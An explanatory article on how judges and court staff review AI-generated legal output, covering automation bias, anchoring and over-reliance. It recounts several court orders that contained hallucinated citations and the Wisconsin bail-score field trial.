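# Human oversight of AI in legal decision-making and the risk of over-reliance

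## How AI output reaches a judge or arbitrator, and who must check it

Human oversight of AI in legal decision-making means that a judge, an arbitrator or someone on their staff reviews AI output before it affects the outcome of a dispute. Courts in many countries now use AI to organise files, search the law and write first drafts, on the understanding that a person still decides. A *tribunal* is any body that decides a legal dispute, and an *arbitral tribunal* is made up of one or more private arbitrators whose decision the parties have agreed to accept.

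The understanding protects the parties only if the person notices when the AI output is wrong. It is doubtful that people do this reliably, and much depends on the kind of output and how it reached them.

### One civil case, from filing to signature

Suppose a company dismisses a 58-year-old sales manager, and she sues it for age discrimination in a US federal court.

The papers a judge receives may already contain AI output, because either side may have used a large language model (LLM) to write them. An LLM is an AI system that produces text, such as a summary or a draft judgment, in response to instructions. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026), a survey of US federal judges, quotes one judge with between 3,500 and 5,500 open cases at any time. That judge expects to miss invented cases cited in the lawyers' briefs unless the opposing lawyer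 points them out.

Judges who use AI themselves often start with a chronology. Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, loads the filings into an AI tool and gets back a timeline of the case and the parties' claims. His law clerks would need 30 minutes to an hour to do the same. The timeline could matter a good deal in the sales manager's case, because her claim may depend on whether her boss's remark about wanting "fresh blood" came before or after the decision to dismiss her.

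Next the company asks for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and attaches hundreds of pages of sworn testimony. Rodriguez told Wu that in a case like this he would upload everything and ask the tool for any statements that appear discriminatory. The tool's answer then determines what the judge reads first, and perhaps what the judge reads at all. One judge in the survey had heard from a colleague about an AI transcript summary that included a witness who never testified. Anyone with the witness list can catch that error, but nothing in a summary would show that it had left out the "fresh blood" remark.

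The familiar danger in legal research is hallucination, in which an LLM presents false content as fact, such as a case that does not exist. After finishing a memo, a law clerk whose judge answered the survey asked an AI, out of curiosity, for a memo on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases the AI cited were fake. Research tools built on legal databases link to real cases, which makes invented cases less likely, but they can still misstate what a case decided. Wu cites a 2024 Stanford University study in which such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17% to 33% of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved significantly since.

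The judge can also ask for something closer to a recommendation, in which case the output bears directly on the question the judge must decide. Christopher Patterson, chief judge of a Florida circuit court, described asking a tool to analyse the law based on the parties' pleadings and getting an answer on whether good law supports a claim. Rodriguez sometimes asks for questions to put to an attorney, or for weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument.

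Finally, AI can help draft the reasons for a decision. Rodriguez, Patterson and Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, all told Wu that they decide first and then use AI to help write the ruling. Rodriguez does this only in areas of law he feels he knows well. Deciding first is a matter of personal discipline, and a judge could just as easily ask for the draft first and decide while reading it. In either case, the judge edits and signs the ruling and is then responsible for every sentence.

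### Checking a score and checking an argument

Much of the research on judges and AI concerns risk assessment tools, which would never appear in the sales manager's case. These statistical tools score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing, and courts use the scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) divides the research on these tools into three questions: how well the scores predict, how they compare with human predictions, and how they change what judges decide. Human oversight depends mostly on the third question, where the review finds substantial gaps in what researchers know. Research on judges who work with LLMs is newer, but it includes a trial in Pakistan of a tool called JudgeGPT.

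A tool might give a defendant a score of 7 out of 10 for the risk of missing a hearing. The judge can check the inputs, such as whether the two earlier missed hearings on the record are really his. The judge can also ask whether something outside the formula, such as a new job or a hospital stay, changes the risk. But nobody can establish that day whether 7 is the right score, because it expresses a probability about the future. Only the records of many defendants can show whether people who score 7 miss hearings as often as the tool predicts. Even those records are incomplete, because defendants whom judges keep in jail have no opportunity to miss a hearing.

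A ten-page draft judgment contains dozens of claims, and the judge can test most of them right away. The judge can check whether a cited case exists and decided what the draft says it did, whether a remark appears on the cited page of the testimony, and whether the conclusion follows. A text is therefore easier to check than a score in principle, but checking so many claims takes far more work. The draft also contains reasons for its conclusions, and if they are fluent, they can persuade a busy reader to stop checking.

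Acceptance is also harder to observe with a draft judgment than with a risk score. Releasing a defendant despite a high score is clearly an *override*, a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. But a judge might rewrite a third of a draft's sentences and still keep its version of the facts, its order of issues and its result, so counting the edits would make the review look more thorough than it was. Findings about bail scores are therefore useful but weak evidence about draft judgments.

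### In the loop and on the loop

*Human in the loop* means that a person reviews each AI output before it takes effect and can reject it. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (Banks, 2026) applies the phrase to judges who review each output of a decision support system and choose whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it.

A human *on* the loop monitors a system that acts by itself, and steps in when something looks wrong. For example, a registry official might watch software sort new claims into fast and slow tracks, and occasionally move one by hand. Under *full automation*, the output takes effect with no person involved, as would happen if software entered judgment on an unpaid invoice as soon as the deadline for a defence passed.

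Courts in Europe appear to keep a person somewhere in the process. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), covers an inventory of 176 court technology tools, most of them European, and mentions no reports of fully automated decision-making without human supervision. Of the 51 tools added to the inventory in 2025, 33 are for decision support, which includes summarising texts and calculating scales for sentencing and compensation. This suggests that new tools increasingly bear on the decision itself, but the inventory relies largely on submissions from CEPEJ's own network, so it is a poor guide to how many judges use them.

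Having a person check AI output guarantees very little about the quality of the check. *Meaningful human oversight* is review by a person who has the knowledge, time, information and authority to change the result, and who uses them. A judge who must sign 200 AI-drafted orders by Friday has the authority but probably not the time. Judges often can't make that time themselves, which is one reason the EU AI Act puts duties on the *deployer*, the body that uses an AI system under its authority, such as a court administration.

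### Four ways to misjudge an output

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence because the machine has already produced an answer. In the sales manager's case, the AI chronology might place the "fresh blood" remark after her dismissal, although an email in the file places it before. The judge, who already has a chronology, might never open that email.

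*Over-reliance* is accepting an AI output that is wrong. For example, an AI draft wrongly states that a claimant filed her claim too late, and the judge dismisses the claim on that ground.

*Under-reliance* means rejecting an AI output that is correct. For example, a judge who distrusts chatbots might ignore an appeal ruling cited in an AI research memo, even though it governs the case, and apply the wrong test. This harms the losing party as much as over-reliance does, though it attracts fewer headlines.

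*Anchoring* is the influence of a first figure, draft or proposed answer on a later judgment. If an AI draft proposes $200,000 for lost earnings, a judge who would have awarded $90,000 from the pay records alone might read those records carefully and still award $160,000. The draft would then have raised the award by $70,000, even though the judge checked the records and departed from the proposed figure.

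Automation bias and anchoring describe how a person thinks, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe how the person's decision compares with the right answer. The share of AI outputs a judge accepts is therefore a poor measure of over-reliance or under-reliance. If a judge signs 95 of 100 AI drafts and five of the 100 are faulty, the judge may have rejected all five faulty drafts, or signed them and rejected five sound ones. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know beforehand which drafts are wrong. Testers can arrange this with a *seeded error*, a known mistake placed in test material to see whether reviewers find it.

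### Who does the checking

Someone else has often handled AI output before it reaches the judge who signs the decision. In the United States, this person is commonly a law clerk, usually a young lawyer who spends a year or two researching and drafting for one judge. Court attorneys, also called staff attorneys, do similar work as longer-term employees of the court. In arbitration, a tribunal secretary may organise the file and sometimes prepare parts of the award, which the arbitrators sign.

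Each time someone passes a text on, information about where it came from can be lost. A memo looks much the same whether the clerk or an LLM wrote it, so the judge may give an LLM's memo the trust that the clerk has earned over months of careful work. In 2025, lawyers alerted two federal judges to invented citations and false quotations in the judges' own court documents. Wu reports that the judges attributed the errors to a clerk and an intern who had used AI.

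Chambers rules do not close the gap. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third of judges permitted or encouraged AI use by their staff, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. Some judges said they did not know what their staff used AI for. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to under-report their staff's use than to exaggerate it. One judge who used no AI tools reported that their spouse did and passed on the research findings.

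Staff may also choose not to disclose that they used AI. Maranhão (2024), in *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro*, a study for Brazil's National Council of Justice, found that most of the judges and court staff who responded did not tell colleagues or superiors about their use of generative AI. Many were unsure whether using it was lawful or ethical. Maranhão warns that such doubts can lead to concealment and make internal review harder, and recommends that courts provide an official tool, partly to make the use more open. On that reasoning, a judge who bans AI may know less about how staff prepared a draft than one who allows it and asks whether they used it.

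### How many judges use it

The best figures for the United States come from the same survey, which Northwestern University researchers led and published in March 2026. They drew a random sample of 502 from 1,738 active federal judges, in proportion to the numbers of bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. In December 2025, 112 judges (22.3%) responded. Of those, 61.6% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, and 22.4% did so daily or weekly.

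The first of those figures is less certain than it looks. In a later question, 51% ticked "I don't use AI in my work". They included 15 judges who had just reported using one of the tools, three of them weekly. Some may not count the AI features of a research database as AI, and the survey didn't define the term. A fair estimate is that about half to three-fifths of respondents use AI.

Judges used AI mostly in the early stages of a case. Of the 110 judges who answered the question on tasks, 30.0% used AI for legal research and 15.5% used it to review documents. Only two judges (1.8%) used it to draft documents for filing in cases. Five said it informed their decisions and two said it made them, but there is no indication of what kind of decisions they meant.

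Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but a larger problem is that 390 judges did not respond. The true share of AI users in the sample could range from 14%, if none of those judges used AI, to 91%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether AI users were more or less likely to reply. Response rates also varied, from 33.7% of bankruptcy judges to 11.8% of appeals judges, only six of whom answered. Rodriguez, an enthusiastic AI user, is a co-author, although only the Northwestern team had access to the raw responses. The survey also leaves out state judges, who are the large majority of American judges.

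The evidence on state courts is mostly anecdotal. *Judicial use of generative AI*, a project of the National Center for State Courts and partners, draws on interviews with 13 state and federal judges in ten states in late 2025. All 13 used generative AI in their work, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*, but they were known early adopters, so the result doesn't show how common such use is among other judges.

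In Brazil, about half of the judges and court staff who answered Maranhão's survey had tried generative AI by 2024, though not necessarily for court work, and most of those users did so rarely or occasionally. Most used tools freely available on the internet, and very few had one from their court. That may be changing quickly. *Mapeamento de IA no Poder Judiciário* (2025), the National Council of Justice's (CNJ's) own count of AI projects in Brazilian courts, lists 157 projects, of which 128 (81.5%) date from 2024 or 2025.

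## Why reviewers over-trust AI analysis, and court orders where checking failed

Psychologists documented automation bias in aviation long before LLMs existed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, attribute it to technical, psychological, social and normative factors that can interact, which makes it hard to combat. The classic experiments explain how a careful person comes to miss an error, but most of them tested students rather than judges, so they don't show how often judges miss one.

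### Why a careful reader stops checking

People usually stop looking for evidence once they have an answer that seems good enough. An AI tool gives reviewers an answer before they start looking, so they tend to search less. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simulated flight task. All the students could see the gauges, and some also had a computer aid that alerted them to events. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

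Something similar seems to have happened to Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico defence lawyer. He gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of a murder trial and then filed an appeal brief containing testimony from witnesses who did not exist. According to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* (2026), he told the state's supreme court that he had presumed he would get "a bulletproof summary". Searching the transcript for the witnesses' names would have exposed the error. The court fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt.

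**Anchoring on a draft.** In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The usual explanation is that people start from the number they saw and adjust it too little. Another is that the number brings to mind facts that fit it.

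A draft judgment is probably a stronger anchor than a number from a wheel, because it comes with reasons. A law clerk's draft anchors the judge too, but the judge can ask the clerk which cases she read and what made her hesitate. An LLM will answer the same questions, but its answer is more generated text and not a reliable record of how it produced the draft.

**Fluent and confident text.** Readers tend to believe text more when it is easy to read. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) found that people judged short factual statements true slightly more often when the colour of the text made it easy to read against the background. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) found that longer explanations from an LLM raised people's confidence in its answers even when the extra length did not make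 the answers more accurate.

Relying on polish is often reasonable with human work. A lawyer who writes a well-organised memo with full citations has probably read the cases, because it is difficult to write one otherwise. An LLM can produce the same polish, including invented cases with party names, a court and a year, so polish no longer indicates that anyone has read the cases.

Busy people check automation less because they focus on the tasks that nobody else is doing. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people three flight tasks at once and automated one of them. People whose automation had constant reliability noticed only about a third of its failures, while those whose automation alternated between high and low reliability noticed about four-fifths. When people only had to monitor the automation, they caught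 nearly all the failures.

Court work looks more like the first set-up. Saxena (2026) reports in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* that speakers at a Stanford conference described judges who handle more than 100 cases on some mornings. Heavy caseloads are also a main reason courts want AI, so the judges who would benefit most from an AI draft may also have the least time to check it.

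**Diffused responsibility.** In Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students overheard what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. A draft order that passes from an intern to a clerk to a judge creates a similar situation, because each can assume that another will check the citations.

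Adding a reviewer can therefore let more errors through. Suppose one clerk working alone catches 80% of errors and misses 20%. Two clerks who each keep up that standard, and whose misses are unrelated, would together miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because of the other and catches only 40%, together they would miss 36%. It also matters what people are held accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, found that students made fewer errors when they had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for other things, such as speed, did not reduce errors.

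### Why rare errors get through

People are worse at finding things that are rarely there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a target object in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When targets were rare, participants learned that there was almost never one to find and gave up sooner.

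It can even be rational to check less as errors become rarer. A check is worth its time only if the chance of an error, multiplied by the harm the error would do, exceeds the cost of checking:

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose that checking a draft order takes two hours, and that an error the judge misses takes everyone involved 40 hours to fix through motions, letters and a new order. Checking is then worthwhile if the chance of an error is above 5%.

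The judge has to estimate that chance from experience. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that every error rate was equally likely at the outset. If *k* of the first *n* drafts were wrong, the rule puts the chance that the next one is wrong at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no experience, the estimate is 1/2. After 18 correct drafts it is 1/20, the break-even point in this example. After 50 correct drafts it is 1/52, or about 2%, and the expected loss from not checking is about 46 minutes. A two-hour check no longer seems worth it, although an error would do as much harm as before.

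This reasoning has two problems. The judge does the checking, but most of the harm from a missed error falls on the parties, so a judge who considers only the trouble an error causes chambers will stop checking too early. The estimate also assumes that all 50 drafts were correct. If the judge skimmed most of them, the judge knows only that nobody complained about them.

Fifty drafts is also a small sample. A tool that gets 6% of drafts wrong would still produce 50 good ones in a row about one time in 22. And the next draft may concern an area of law where the tool is much weaker.

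The calculation also changes if the judge applies it to each kind of check separately. Finding out whether a cited case exists takes perhaps two minutes. If a fake citation wastes 40 hours, looking up every citation is worthwhile even when only one in 1,000 is fake. Even if errors are rare enough to excuse a judge from rereading the whole trial record, that doesn't excuse never looking up the citations.

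### Whether better models make review worse

Reviewers of a more accurate model see longer runs of correct output, so they may check less. Suppose a tool makes an error in 10% of drafts and the judge catches 80% of those errors. Two faulty drafts in every 100 then get through. If a newer version makes an error in only 4% of drafts, but the judge checks less and catches 40% of those errors, 2.4 in every 100 get through. The court then issues slightly more faulty orders than before, even though the tool has improved.

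The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Saxena reports that the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit reprimanded a lawyer whose AI tool had cited real cases but invented quotations from them. Someone who checked only that the cases existed would have missed the invented quotations.

If the newer version errs in only 1% of drafts, at most one faulty draft in 100 gets through even if the judge checks nothing, which is half the number that got through before. A better model makes the outcome worse only if checking declines enough to outweigh the drop in errors. Checking may also take less work, because software can look up every citation automatically, although a reviewer can over-trust that software too.

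Publicity about AI hallucinations is probably a weak safeguard against over-trust. One of the New Mexico justices told Aarons that lawyers relying on hallucinations was a front-page story every day, yet Aarons had still relied on one. The larger worry is that a judge used to a tool with a 1% error rate will check it no more carefully when using it for a kind of case in which it errs far more often.

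### Misplaced trust or no review at all

A court order containing invented cases shows that checking failed, but not how. The judge may have read the AI text, believed it and signed the order. Automation bias is a plausible explanation for that failure, and a rule that nothing goes on the docket, the court's official record of a case, without the judge's sign-off would do little to prevent it. Alternatively, the court may have issued the text before anyone reviewed it, in which case training judges to recognise automation bias would do little to help, because no reviewer had relied on the text.

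Laux and Ruschemeier argue that automation bias is difficult to prove in a particular case, partly because there is often no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Invented citations avoid that problem because anyone can check whether a case exists, but they don't show what the reader was thinking. For that, we mostly depend on the judges' own accounts. Judges have a reason to prefer the explanation that a draft went out by mistake, because otherwise they would have to admit that they read the invented citations and believed them.

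### The CorMedix opinion

On June 30, 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later listed the reported errors in a letter to Neals. The opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made, credited quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and misstated the outcomes of cited cases.

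The opinion stood for three weeks. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks AI errors in legal documents, told The Washington Times (2025) that the problem was discovered when lawyers tried to cite the opinion in another case. CorMedix's lawyer then wrote to the court on July 22, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

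Neals (2025) explained in an October 20 letter, written for the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to pass on to Grassley, that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. Chambers policy prohibited this, but Neals had only communicated it orally. Someone then docketed an early draft by mistake, before it had gone through the usual levels of review, which include a cite-checking tool. Neals has since put the prohibition in writing and strengthened the review.

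If this is right, automation bias by the judge did not cause the error, because the review never took place. The intern apparently over-relied on ChatGPT, but Neals did not say in the letter whether the intern checked any of its answers, who docketed the draft, or whether he had read any of it himself. His written prohibition addresses only part of the problem, since the intern had already ignored an oral one. A step that prevented anyone from docketing an unreviewed draft would have stopped this opinion.

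Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that Neals issued a corrected opinion in late August and again refused to dismiss the case. This is fairly weak evidence that the errors did not determine the result, because the judge who reconsidered the question had already published an answer to it.

### The Mississippi restraining order

The second order did more damage. On July 20, 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public education. He did so with a temporary restraining order, which holds only until the court can hear the matter properly. PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile commentary that quotes the later appeal ruling, reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the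 complaint, and cited declarations from four people who did not exist or had never taken part. The order also misquoted the law and blamed it for ending programmes that had apparently never existed.

After the state's lawyers asked for a correction, Wingate replaced the order on July 23 and removed the original from public view. News From The States reported that he backdated the new version. When the state asked how the errors had happened, he ruled that the court did not have to explain them, according to Smith (2025) in *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI*.

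Wingate did explain the errors in October, after Grassley (2025) had also written to him. Wingate (2025) stated that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together public information from the docket. An early draft then went onto the docket without the standard review, which he called "a lapse in human oversight". He had previously described the errors as clerical, and now said he meant a failure to confirm information, not a mistake in the core legal reasoning.

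As in CorMedix, the original order was a draft that nobody had reviewed. But the corrected order still cited a Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Bd. of City of Norfolk*. The error came to light more than a year later, at oral argument in the appeal. By then Wingate had also incorporated the corrected order into a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the lawsuit continues.

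A misfiled draft can't explain this second failure, because chambers already knew the first version was full of errors when it prepared the replacement. Someone may have read the *Cousins* citation and believed it, which would be over-reliance. It is also possible that nobody checked the replacement either, or that someone fixed only the errors the state's lawyers had listed and treated their list as complete. The last explanation best fits the appeal court's finding that Wingate had merely cut the invented facts out of the order, but it remains an inference because his letter does not describe how anyone reviewed the replacement.

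Wingate's new procedures would address most of these possibilities. A second law clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches him, and staff must print every cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Staff cannot print a case that does not exist, so the printing rule catches a fake citation even if both clerks trust the draft. Wingate wrote that he had introduced these measures "immediately", but gave no date. *Cousins* was still in the replacement order when he wrote to the Administrative Office in October, so chambers either never applied the printing rule to that order or applied it badly.

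### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

On October 22, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* (No. 25-60496) and sent the case back to a different district judge. In the opinion, Judge Jerry Smith called the proceedings "a botch job". Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026) reprints the opinion's opening.

It did so only partly because of AI. The panel also held that Wingate had got the law wrong and had accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. The panel might well have overturned the injunction even without the invented citations, but the AI errors weighed heavily in the decision to remove him from the case.

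Legal 500's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) sets out the test for reassigning a case. The court asks whether the judge would have substantial difficulty setting aside views based on mistaken findings, whether the public's regard for the courts would suffer if the same judge kept the case, and whether the benefits of a new judge outweigh the duplicated work. On the first point, the panel relied on the fact that Wingate had deleted the false material without explaining why the order should stand without it. It added that anyone in his position would be tempted to prove his first view right.

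That demanding standard requires a judge who discovers AI errors in an order to delete them and also show that the reasoning holds up without them. *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* (Brewer, 2026) reports that one of the appeal judges asked at argument whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not swayed the decision. Wingate had assured everyone that they hadn't, but with no record of how he had reached his decision, the panel could rely only on his assurance.

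The panel did not establish automation bias either. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. The remark is sarcastic, but a reader of the orders really can't tell which sentences came from the judge, the clerk or the tool. Judge Haynes concurred only in the opinion's last paragraph, so the full panel did not endorse the harshest language. The plaintiffs still had several weeks to seek a rehearing when the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reported the ruling.

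### A judge who did the research himself

A state judge in Oklahoma told an investigator from the State Bureau of Investigation that he had himself used ChatGPT for research, and that an order he had drafted cited two cases that do not exist. The law firm Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts the episode without naming him.

This is probably the closest of these cases to automation bias. The same person asked the question, read the answer and put it in an order, so the error can't be blamed on a draft released from chambers by mistake. A search for the two cases would have found nothing, so he very likely never looked them up. We don't know whether he trusted ChatGPT, didn't know that it could invent cases, or knew and was in a hurry. Training would help most if he didn't know, but a compulsory citation check would have caught the error whatever the reason.

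### Orders that lawyers drafted

American trial judges often ask one side's lawyers to write a proposed order, which the judge can then edit and sign. A judge who does this may be reviewing AI text without knowing it.

A Georgia trial judge refused a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been sentenced to life in prison for murder, in an order that a prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, had largely prepared with the help of AI. At the appeal hearing in March 2026, the chief justice of the Georgia Supreme Court said that the order cited at least five cases that didn't exist. At least five more did not support the point the order cited them for, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026) recounts.

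Payne's lawyer told the justices that he had not noticed the false citations in the filings, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026). The prosecutor, the judge and an opposing lawyer with every reason to look for the errors had therefore all missed them. Diffused responsibility would lead to this result, though nobody has shown that any of the three was relying on the others to check.

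Leslie's proposed order was 37 pages long, and the signed order was 33. Leslie said that someone had revised her version. If so, a person in the judge's chambers may have worked through the text and left the fake cases in, which would suggest misplaced trust rather than no review. The page counts alone don't prove this. If the judge did trust the text, she was probably trusting a prosecutor, because there is no sign that she knew AI was involved. Warning her about automation bias would not have helped unless she also suspected that AI had produced the order.

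The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia High Court Admonishes D.A.'s Office, Over "Vehement" Dissent* (2026) reports that the Georgia Supreme Court told trial courts to review proposed orders on the understanding that lawyers may have used AI to prepare them. The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. It also vacated the order and told the trial judge to write a new one without help from either side's lawyers, so Payne's appeal on the merits had to wait.

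The problem recurred within weeks. On June 10, the Georgia Court of Appeals vacated part of a ruling in a race discrimination dispute because the trial judge had signed an order drafted by the plaintiffs' lawyer that contained several legal errors and at least one hallucinated case. The court found it "regrettable" that the judge had not caught the errors, according to CBS News' *Georgia appeals court warns against AI-generated fake legal citations*.

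California may have a similar precedent, but the evidence is second-hand. According to Saxena, Yvonne Campos, a San Diego judge, told a conference in April 2026 that a state appeal court had reprimanded a trial judge in March for signing an order without checking the parties' citations. Saxena gives the case as *Campos v. Munoz*, 118 Cal. App. 5th 1112, and reports Judge Campos's view that it makes signing unchecked AI work grounds for discipline.

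Both the case name and the holding need confirming against the published opinion before anyone relies on them. The first party in the reported name has the same surname as the speaker, which may be a coincidence or a reporting error. An appeal court can also criticise a judge without ruling that the conduct is a disciplinary offence. If the account is accurate, the trial judge never checked the citations, but it is unclear from this whether the judge read the rest of the order and found it convincing.

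### How the errors came to light

In New Jersey, Mississippi and Georgia, people outside the judge's chambers found the errors. They were opposing lawyers, lawyers in an unrelated case, or appeal judges. Such checking works best when both sides have lawyers with the time and money to check a ruling. Speakers at the Stanford conference said that three-quarters of litigants appear without a lawyer. In arbitration, a losing party may have to raise the matter itself, as in *LaPaglia v. Valve*, where the claimant accused the arbitrator of using AI to write the award.

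Counts of known incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often judges over-rely on AI. Charlotin's database had nearly 250 entries in August 2025, only four of which involved judicial rulings, and CBS News later put the worldwide total at more than 1,600. The increase could reflect more errors, more AI use or more people looking for errors. The database is also limited to errors that someone can identify, and an invented case is among the easiest to prove. If an AI summary left out the "fresh blood" remark in the sales manager's case, the order would contain no fake citation for an outsider to find.

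## What experiments and court data show about reliance on AI advice

A researcher measuring how often judges accept wrong AI output has to know what the AI advised, whether the advice was right, and what the judge would have decided without it. Studies of real judges rarely establish whether particular advice was right, because most concern predictions about defendants. The best evidence here on advice that can be checked comes from law students.

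### The Wisconsin bail trial

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool for bail hearings, uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the choice is between cash bail, which the person must pay to get out of jail, and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return.

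Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe is the first randomised field trial of such scores with real judicial decisions. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but showed it to the judge only when the case number ended in an even digit. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence and prosecutors could not influence them, so chance effectively decided which scores the judge saw. The judge also always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the defendant's job and family.

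The trial included cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, but these interim results cover 1,891 people from the first 12 months. Overall, the score hardly changed how severe the judge's decisions were. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of the 943 cases without a score and 705 of the 948 cases with one.

Those totals matched, but there was a shift in who got bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared each decision with the tool's recommendation, including in the cases where the judge never saw the recommendation.

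| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended signature bond, judge agreed | 510 | 543 |
| Tool recommended signature bond, judge set cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge agreed | 149 | 173 |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Agreement with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review states that judges who received the PSA followed it 70% of the time, but that figure fits the cases in which the judge had not seen the score. The effect of showing the score was the difference in agreement between cases in which judges saw it and cases in which they did not. This difference was 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

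Seeing the score shifted the judge's decisions in both directions, and the two shifts almost cancelled out. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the score and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the score and 11% with it.

Agreement with a tool is therefore not in itself over-reliance. The judge agreed with the PSA in seven cases out of ten without seeing its score, presumably because both used much of the same information. A court that recorded only decisions made with the score would see 75.5% agreement and might conclude that its judge was deferring to the tool.

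### Did the judge make more mistakes?

Court records show only one of the two mistakes a judge can make in a bail decision. If the judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the arrest appears in the records, but nothing shows when a person given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

Random assignment gets around this problem. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be about the same with and without the score. So if the score leads the judge to give signature bonds to more of these people, it must also lead the judge to set unnecessary bail for equally many fewer. That gives a formula that uses only people whom the judge released on a signature bond:

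*change in error rate* = *change in share released who offended* − *change in share released who did not*

In the data that Imai and colleagues first published, people who received a signature bond and went on to commit a new crime made up 22.4% of all cases in the trial arm without the score and 21.3% in the arm with it. People who received a signature bond and did not commit a new crime made up 52.4% of cases without the score and 53.1% with it. Together, these differences mean that errors were just under two percentage points lower with the score. By the same calculation, errors rose by about one point for missed hearings and two points for violent crime.

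None of these changes is distinguishable from chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues repeated the analysis on slightly updated data, adjusting for the defendants' characteristics, and found no significant change in any of the three outcomes. They reported the same result in the journal version, published in September 2025.

Even if the judge over-relied on the PSA, the trial could easily have missed it. A simple comparison of the two arms has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Suppose the score only ever moved decisions towards its recommendation, and every decision it changed went from right to wrong. Errors would then have risen by 5.6 points, which is within that margin. The adjusted analysis may be somewhat more precise, but realistic over-reliance would also be much less extreme than this.

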